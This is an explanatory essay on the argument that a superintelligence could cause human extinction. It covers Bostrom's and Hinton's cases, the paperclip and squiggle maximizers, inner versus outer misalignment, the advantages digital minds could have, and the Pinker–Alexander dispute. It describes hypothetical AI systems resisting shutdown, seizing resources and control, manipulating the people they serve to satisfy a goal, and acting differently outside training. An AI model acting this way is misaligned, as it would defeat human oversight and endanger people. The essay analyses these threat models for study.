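# Superintelligence and the argument that it could cause human extinction by pursuing its assigned task

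## What superintelligence means and how the extinction argument runs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that thinks far better than people do at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the usual definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he describes an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom argues that such a system could cause human extinction if people gave it the wrong goal. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, has given similar warnings since 2023. Both argue that the machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, because survival, resources and control would help it with its task, even if the task were dull.

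### What the definition covers

Bostrom's definition has changed over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A short essay, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), was stricter and required superiority in every significant cognitive domain. The 2014 book is looser, because it compares the system with "humans" rather than the best human brains, and "virtually all" allows for an exception or two. These differences barely affect the argument, since nobody in this debate is worried about a machine that narrowly beats the average person. The mention of social skills does matter, because it means that a system that proved theorems brilliantly but could not persuade, bargain or read social cues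 would not meet the definition.

The 1998 paper leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition also doesn't specify goals, so a superintelligence could be kind, cruel or neither.

Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, even though they do things that no individual can. He argues that they are not unified enough to count as one intellect and that they are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. This leaves it unclear whether a superintelligence has to outperform each human separately or all of them working together. In 2003 Bostrom expected it to do science much better than any individual human, but only "possibly" better than all humans combined. The difference matters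 a great deal for whether people could resist such a system.

The definition excludes programs that surpass humans only at particular tasks, such as chess. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. But IBM's Deep Blue needed only a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it could do nothing but play chess. By 2014, Bostrom could list superhuman programs for checkers, backgammon, Othello and Scrabble as well. Even together, these programs would not amount to a superintelligence, because none can take up a task that its makers did not build it for.

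Human-level general AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system with roughly the general ability of a median human, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks that interest people. The boundary between them is blurry because current models already exceed humans in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

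Other writers define these terms differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still be poor at philosophy or friendship. Another defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom writes only "greatly" and doesn't specify how much.

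### From Good to Hinton

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement speeds up the next. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

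Some people who repeat the passage drop that proviso. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for instance, the sentence stops just before it. Good was not sounding an alarm, and the same collection includes his claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Bostrom's 1998 paper was mainly about when superhuman AI would arrive. Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and argued that it would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the designers would choose the system's original motivations and might have no way to stop it afterwards. Even so, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect humanity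 against other dangers such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He also proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same subgoals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined both theses with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and reached a wide audience. In its introduction, he concedes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", a line Andrew Leonard picked out in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014).

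Hinton came to the subject through engineering. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and he left Google in May 2023 partly to say publicly that he had changed his mind.

Hinton said he left Google because of his age and because his view of digital intelligence had changed. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that days later, Hinton warned that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals. He said the systems will quickly find that gaining more control is "a very good subgoal" because it helps with the others.

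KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'* covers an interview in which Hinton added that there are "very few examples of more intelligent things controlled by less intelligent things". Fortune (2023) has a darker variant, in which a leader such as Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own subgoals and they arrive at "I need to get more power". The robots' interest in power comes from their own planning, not from the leader's wickedness.

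### Goals, subgoals and paperclips

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal.

Suppose a man in Bristol has the final goal of spending Saturday with his sister, who lives in Leeds. He needs a train ticket, so he needs money, and he has to be up by six. If his sister rings on Friday to say that she is coming to Bristol instead, he no longer has a reason to buy the ticket or get up early, but he still wants to see her. He wanted the ticket only as a means to that end. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because an agent can pursue a subgoal in this way without any inner urge towards it. Some subgoals are also more widely useful than others. The ticket is good for only one journey, but having money and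 staying alive would help with almost any plan.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Intelligence in this sense helps a man work out how to get to Leeds, but it is separate from his goal of visiting someone there. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended, however well it plans.

The paperclip thought experiment, which appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper, applies these terms to a machine. Bostrom first writes that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how this could happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions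 of space into paperclip factories.

Those passages do not explain how people die. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, given while promoting the book, Bostrom (2014) offers two reasons why the machine might eliminate humans: they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that it could make into paperclips.

The example was meant to show that a goal without malice can be lethal when a powerful enough agent pursues it without limit. It was also aimed at the tendency to picture a superintelligence as a clever human. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports Bostrom's complaint that this tendency leads people to look for a hostile organisation or an evil motive behind any disaster.

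The paperclip scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. Paperclips suit it because they are dull, and Bostrom told Salon that the goal could be anything. The system would not need a robot body, since it might get people to act for it. It may understand that a planet of paperclips is worthless to people, but its goal gives it no reason to stop making them.

### The argument in five steps

Bostrom and Hinton make the case in several places and with different emphases. Put together, it runs as follows.

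1. People can build a system that is far better than humans at virtually all cognitive work.
2. The system's goal omits human survival or gives it too little weight.
3. In pursuing that goal, the system adopts survival, resources and control as subgoals.
4. The system has the ability and the freedom to secure these against human resistance.
5. People die, as a side effect of what the system does or because they are obstacles to it.

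An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, breaks the argument down differently. It derives the takeover from three premises: a superintelligence could take control of all resources on Earth, its intelligence would not determine its final goals, and it would seek resources whatever those goals were.

Step 2 requires more than the map's premise that intelligence does not determine a system's goal. That premise allows for a good goal as well as a terrible one, so step 2 also needs a reason to expect that the actual goal will leave people out. Bostrom's reason is that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Step 4 also goes beyond the map's premise about means, because it requires that the system be free to use them.

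The five steps do not specify when superintelligence will be built, and a system first built in 2300 would satisfy step 1 just as well as an earlier one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which restates Bostrom's case to attack it, begins with the premise that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. That premise affects how urgent the matter is.

If all five steps could hold together, then a superintelligence *could* cause extinction, which is the claim at issue here. The Karlsruhe map attributes a stronger claim to Bostrom, that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. This stronger claim requires each step to be reasonably probable given the ones before it, and someone can accept that the whole sequence is possible while thinking it very unlikely.

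The sequence might also stop before extinction, with a system taking control but leaving people alive, either from indifference or because it had some use for them. That would be disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not people survive. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both extinction and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a warning about existential risk is not always a prediction that everyone will die.

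### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Step 2 can come true in two quite different ways, which popular accounts tend to run together.

In the literal version, the system has exactly the goal that people gave it, and the fault lies in what they asked for. An excerpt from Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, imagines an AI whose final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While the system is weak, the best way to do this is to behave as the sponsor hoped, by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and earning money. As it grows more capable, its work gets better and everyone is pleased. Eventually, with its goal unchanged, it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves that goal more fully and reliably than good work did.

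Even if a superintelligent system knew what its sponsor meant, it might not act on that knowledge. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, discusses a similar case, in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles. The AI knows what they meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers had in mind when they chose that goal.

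In the training version of the argument, the system never acquires the assigned goal. Developers typically adjust a modern AI system over many rounds so that it scores better on a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, rather than writing a goal into its code. The score depends on what the system does, not on why it does it. A system that aims to help people and one that aims only at high scores may therefore behave alike throughout training, then behave differently in circumstances that training did not include.

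The paperclip story can also be read this way. Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, trace the idea to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Many readers thought the moral was that someone had foolishly told a machine to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people gave the AI some different goal, and its internal processes settled on something that looks arbitrary to a human. The newer name refers to the tiny molecular squiggles that the machine fills the universe with, which nobody requested. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, and use "outer alignment failure" for cases where people specify the wrong goal.

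Better instructions would, in principle, fix the literal version but not the training version, where the system's goal is not the one in the instructions. Strictly speaking, only the literal version fits the description of a machine that causes extinction by pursuing its assigned task. In the training version, the system might do its assigned task well for years because the task happened to serve some other goal. From step 3 onwards the argument is the same for both, because a machine that seeks paperclips on request and one that seeks squiggles by accident would both need electricity and raw materials, and both would need to keep people from switching them off.

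## What could let a machine outthink people

Step 1 of the extinction argument holds that people can build a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive work. Bostrom and Hinton both accept it, for different reasons. Bostrom compares the brain with what physics would allow a machine to do. Hinton compares it with the neural networks that companies already run, and thinks those networks can share what they learn in a way no brain can.

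### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. By his figures, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

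To such a mind the outside world would almost stand still. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which a friend drops a teacup and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate, because a cup takes a little under half a second to fall a metre, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter at ten thousand times human speed.

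A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general fields. It does best at work that can be split into parts, such as searching a huge program for errors, where each member can take a different file. Those existing systems presumably include companies and scientific communities, so this form at least would outperform groups of people, not just individuals.

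A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains this by comparing humans with other animals. Speeding up a chimpanzee's brain a thousandfold would probably not enable it to do algebra. Bostrom's own example is eyesight. Seeing a room full of objects takes a massive amount of computation, yet people find it effortless and find geometry problems hard, because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A machine with equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy might handle those subjects as easily as people see.

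Quality is the hardest of these to measure, and *Superintelligence 5* says it isn't obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean. The answer depends partly on whether intelligence is a single quantity. Speed and numbers are easier to compare. A mind running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks these differences would fade in the long run, since a superintelligence of any form could eventually develop the others.

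### Bostrom's list of advantages

Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list.

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using huge numbers of them at once. This works well for recognising a face, but badly for any calculation in which each step has to wait for the one before. The brain can't get through much more than a hundred such steps in under a second.

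Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, and light travels about 2.5 million times faster. Bostrom uses this difference to compare how large a biological brain and an electronic system could be if any two parts had to be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal can cover 60 centimetres in the five milliseconds available each way, which limits the brain to about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

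The skull is a tighter limit in practice. It holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas the owner of a data centre can add computing power by putting up another building. Intelligence doesn't depend on size alone, though. The human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's but only a fifth as large as a sperm whale's.

Human working memory holds about four or five items at a time, and Bostrom suggests that a mind that could hold more could directly grasp some relationships that people have to work out slowly on paper. He also cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held in 2014. Unlike processors, brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades.

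The software advantages are less familiar and possibly more important. Researchers can change one setting in a program, watch what happens and change it back, which would be far harder with a living brain. They can also copy the program. Training forty more surgeons takes many years, but forty more copies of a program would be ready as soon as the files were copied, provided there were forty machines to run them. The copies could all have the same goal, which would spare them many of the quarrels of a human organisation. They might also pool their memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise every hour, so that each knows what all the others have learned.

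### What a speed-up would be worth

A mind running at a thousand times human speed would do about 19 years of thinking in a week. At ten thousand times it would do about 190 years, and at a million times about 19,000, which is longer than people have been farming. Bostrom says a millionfold speed-up would allow a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years.

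Processors run ten million times faster than neurons, but this does not mean a machine could do 190,000 years of thinking in a week, because one tick of a processor is not one thought. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each carried 200 signals a second, the brain would handle 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. A single processor core that did one operation per tick would be ten million times slower than that, taking nearly four months to work through one second of the brain's activity.

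This calculation is crude, because neurons mostly fire well below their peak rate and real chips do many operations per clock cycle. Still, it shows that an artificial mind's speed would depend on how much hardware it had and how much computing each thought took, as well as on clock speed. Bostrom accepts that brains rely on parallelism. In 2014 he wrote that their total computing power still compared well with digital computers, and that only the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

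Sotala, who has written about the advantages of digital minds, says nobody knows how much processing power one would need. For emulations of human brains, he cites a likely range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second. If a computer could run an emulation at a thousand times human speed on the lowest estimate, it would run it at one ten-thousandth of human speed on the highest.

Thinking faster would not speed up the rest of the world. If a research project spends one hour in every hundred waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive, even an infinitely fast thinker could finish it only a hundred times sooner. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might avoid some of this waiting by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Speed would help most in mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting. It would also help in any contest with people, because they would not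 speed up either.

### How a neural network learns

Hinton began comparing brains with digital machines while trying to make computers more like brains. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalls looking for a way to run large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on 30 watts instead of megawatts. For fifty years he had thought that making machines more like brains would make them better. In early 2023 he decided that digital machines had an advantage "the brain can never have".

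A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one raises or lowers activity in the other. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton describes to Mounk a network that recognises birds. One neuron receives input from three pixels on the left, with positive weights, and three on the right, with negative weights. If both sides are equally bright, the inputs cancel out. If the left is brighter, the neuron becomes active, and the network has detected a piece of an edge. Neurons in the next layer respond to edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak, or that form a ring, which might be an eye. In a higher layer, a neuron responds to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head. The last layer combines signals for heads, feet and wings to determine whether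 the image shows a bird.

Nobody could set a billion weights by hand, so training starts with random ones. The untrained network might give a 50 per cent chance that any picture shows a bird. One could then raise a single weight slightly, test the network on a few hundred pictures, keep the change if the answers improved, and move on to the next weight. Hinton says this would work but would take billions of years.

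Backpropagation replaces all those tests with one calculation. The network processes a picture, and the program measures the error, meaning how far the output is from the right answer. The program works backwards from the last layer to the first, using calculus to find how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each weight *w* changes by −η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many times with new pictures. A language model learns the same way, except that the right answer is the next word of a text.

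### Mortal computation

A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so two machines running the same network with the same weights do the same thing. Someone could destroy both machines, load the stored weights onto a third years later, and have the network back. Hinton calls such a model immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

He calls the brain's way of working mortal computation. A brain is analog, meaning it computes with continuously varying physical quantities instead of exact digits. Its connection strengths suit the quirks of its own neurons and would be useless in anyone else's head, so what a person has learned dies with that person unless others have picked it up by watching and listening.

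Exact copies of a network can also share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one network, all with the same weights, and gives each a different part of the internet to read. Each copy calculates how its weights should change based on what it has read. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. The copies are then identical again, and each has benefited from what the other 9,999 read. This works because each weight does the same job in every copy. Two people can't share learning this way because their brains have no matching set of connections to average.

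People have to use language to share what they know. A speaker produces a sentence, and the listener's brain changes its connections so that it might have produced the same sentence. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. He says two digital agents can share a billion bits by averaging their weights, which is ten million times as much. At one sentence every five seconds, a person would have to talk nonstop for about nineteen months to convey a billion bits.

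Geoffrey Hinton's figures for how efficiently digital systems share information vary from talk to talk. According to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, they share it "millions of times" more efficiently than people. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits, which would be ten billion times as much as a sentence. The factor grows with the size of the network, and none of these numbers measures how much anyone has learned.

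Hinton's figures probably make the advantage look larger than it is. Much of what one copy sends will repeat what other copies have found, and some of it will be noise. A 100-bit sentence can also convey a lot because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is closed" is enough for a driver to replan a whole journey. But even if Hinton's lower figure is a thousand times too high, the machines would still share information ten thousand times faster than people do.

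Averaging also requires copies of the same network. To pass knowledge between different networks, engineers use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. According to a summary of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University, also from Stellar Moments, distillation still conveys more information than ordinary speech because the teaching model supplies a probability for each of some 32,000 possible next words or word fragments. Even tiny probabilities can show, for instance, that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

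### Possible minds and existing networks

In 2014, Bostrom already included shared memories in his list of advantages machines could have over people. He added that machines would need a common format to share them, and that the first brain emulations would not have one. The networks Hinton describes share a format because they are copies of each other.

Bostrom, though, is writing about the whole range of minds that someone might build. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that biological minds occupy "a small corner" of that range. His argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so it would still hold if neural networks stopped improving tomorrow. Its weakness is that it shows that greater-than-human intelligence is possible without showing that anyone can build it. Fast processors, large memories and software that anyone can copy count for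 little until someone has a program that can think. Computers in 2014 already had all three and were nowhere near as intelligent as people.

Hinton starts from programs that already learn, so he has less to prove about whether machines can learn. But his argument is mainly about acquiring knowledge, and an encyclopaedia contains more knowledge than any person without being intelligent. He needs a further reason to believe that a system that knows more will also think better.

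In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, but hold far more knowledge than any person. He argues that to fit so much into so few connections, a network has to find what different things have in common. He once asked GPT-4, which had no access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. One good answer doesn't prove much, since the comparison may have appeared in GPT-4's training text.

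Better evidence comes from *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports that Hinton was delighted when an AI settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI used a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to the problem, so it could not have copied the answer from the internet.

### Energy, examples and the cost of copies

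Brains clearly use less energy than digital chips. A neuron can multiply two quantities physically, because a voltage acting on a conductance delivers a charge proportional to both. A digital chip has to switch many transistors to get the same product, and in the Queen's lecture Hinton put the difference at roughly 256 times as many bit operations. Brains are also easier to make, since they grow by themselves, while chips need extremely precise factories.

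Hinton replies that digital computation has to use more energy for the weights to be copyable. *Frontiers of AI*, an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025, records the conclusion that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available. A direct comparison of watts also somewhat understates the machines' efficiency, because one data centre can serve many users at once. Even so, efficiency limits how many artificial minds there could be. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 3.3 million brains at 30 watts each. If one artificial mind needed a megawatt, the same data centre could run only a hundred.

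A more serious objection is that people learn from far fewer examples. Hinton largely agrees. In a *StarTalk* interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he points out that a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for only 2 or 3 billion seconds, which works out to tens of thousands of connections for every second of life. Language models have about a hundredth as many connections and get thousands of times more experience. He concludes that the brain has to get as much as possible out of each experience, while language models have to fit a huge amount of experience into few connections, which backpropagation is good at. This is one reason he suspects the brain doesn't use backpropagation.

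If so, the brain may well learn more from each example, and machines may know more only because they read more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose criticism Lichtenberg also reports, argues that people build a model of the world by living in it, whereas language models memorise the internet. On this view, machines should stop improving when they run out of new text.

Hinton thinks AI systems can produce their own training material. Early Go programs imitated expert players and could never get much better than them. Later versions played against themselves, which gave them an endless supply of new games, and became far better than any human. He suggests that a language model could do something similar by reasoning from its beliefs. If it reached a conclusion that contradicted another belief, it could learn from the mistake without anyone supplying new data.

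This argument is convincing for Go and mathematics, where a program can check whether a move wins or a proof holds. It is less convincing in other areas. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one, and reasoning alone cannot supply a fact the system has never come across. Predicting how a particular government will react to an unprecedented crisis, for example, may depend on learning a lot from very few cases, which brains seem to be good at.

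The last objection is that running many copies of a program takes hardware and electricity, even though making the copies costs almost nothing. Bostrom himself writes only of making enough copies to fill the available hardware. Running a mind faster also costs more. *Scales*, a book chapter on brain emulations, estimates that the cost of running one rises nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. A mind that runs a thousand times faster would then cost about as much as a thousand minds at normal speed, and whoever pays for the computers would have to choose between them. Bostrom answers that hardware keeps improving and that its physical limits are far beyond anything biology can reach.

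Extra copies might also achieve less than expected. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reports counting significant advances in science and technology and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish.

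A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, disagreed and argued that the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment required several delicate layers in exact alignment. The researcher also doubted the count of top discoveries, since people tend to pick out the same small number however much other research is done.

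How much a machine could gain from running many copies of itself depends on what holds scientists back. If the problem is how little they can read, copies that pool what they learn would avoid much of it. If the remaining discoveries are simply harder, a million copies would face the same difficulty. The copies might also all overlook the same things, unless someone found a way to make them approach a question differently.

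## Whether one system could surpass humans at everything

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than humans in virtually all domains. A machine's speed, memory and ease of copying don't guarantee that. A machine could be far better than people at mathematics and still misjudge what a person wants. Whether one system could surpass people at everything depends partly on whether becoming very good at some mental tasks also makes a system good at the others.

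### A formula for general ability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to define intelligence in a way that would fit a person, an animal or a program. After surveying dozens of existing definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

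Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

The agent, π, can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

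*K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to describe it than to write it out. The factor 2^(−*K*) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for most of the total, Υ, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

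Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, the other with a complexity of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. A broad learner that earned a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.113. A specialist that earned 0.1 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complex one would score about 0.013. For the same reason, Deep Blue gets a very low score despite its skill at chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

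Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a computer can get closer and closer to the true value but never reach it. A practical test would have to sample some environments and replace *K* with something easier to compute. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, since a program that is short in one language may be longer in another.

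The formula does not account for the computing resources a system uses, so an enormous table of ready-made answers would score as well as a program that gave the same answers. It also does not account for which problems people care about. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A machine could therefore score higher than people on Υ and still be worse than them at medicine or politics. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by referring to "domains of interest", though it does not specify whose interest counts.

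The same paper uses a game to show why no mind could be best at everything. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will say yes every time. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes, and a dim player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ, would lose to a dim player in some games like this, because whatever an agent does, someone could describe an environment in which it does badly. Bostrom therefore needs to say "virtually all" rather than "all".

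The "No Free Lunch" theorem seems to go further. It implies that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure gives simple problems more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski object to that weighting in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that simplicity and complexity exist side by side throughout nature. They may be right about the exact weights, but some methods can still do better than others on average if the world has regularities that a learner can find and exploit, and the success of science shows that it does.

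### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. The current round of the dispute began in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In a passage that *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes in full, Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power. He says they extend a line from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and end with an omniscient superintelligence.

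Pinker holds instead that intelligence always comes from some mechanism, and each mechanism is "good at solving some problems but not others". He adds that such a system can know only as much about the world as observation and experiment have revealed. He returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins (2026) awards him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir.

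Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that IQ scores rank people but don't measure amounts of intelligence. A score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. If intelligence can only be ranked in this way, a straight line on a graph of AI progress may not mean much.

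Bostrom's definition doesn't need a unit of intelligence. If Anna swims, cycles and runs faster than Ben, we know she is the better triathlete without measuring "triathletic ability". We need a common scale only if Ben is the faster swimmer, because then the winner depends on how long each stage is. A machine that beat people in virtually every domain would be like Anna. But the lack of a single scale makes this harder, because the machine has to beat people in each domain separately.

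### Alexander's reply

Alexander says his argument requires only the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and thinks the series will at some point pass human intelligence.

He also points to Pinker's record. In 2022, Gary Marcus found that early GPT models could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", arguing that huge training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could add two and one, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

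Pinker was wrong about the blunders. But he had also said that even if bigger models avoided them, this would not show that the models were approaching artificial general intelligence, so their success does not answer his main objection.

Models can keep improving without ever overtaking people. If human ability is 1, and successive models reach 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, each is better than the last and none reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but replies that nobody has given a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human ability is a natural limit, since a data centre, unlike a skull, can keep growing. But it doesn't prove that the limit is far above people in every domain, and the limit could easily be higher in some domains than in others.

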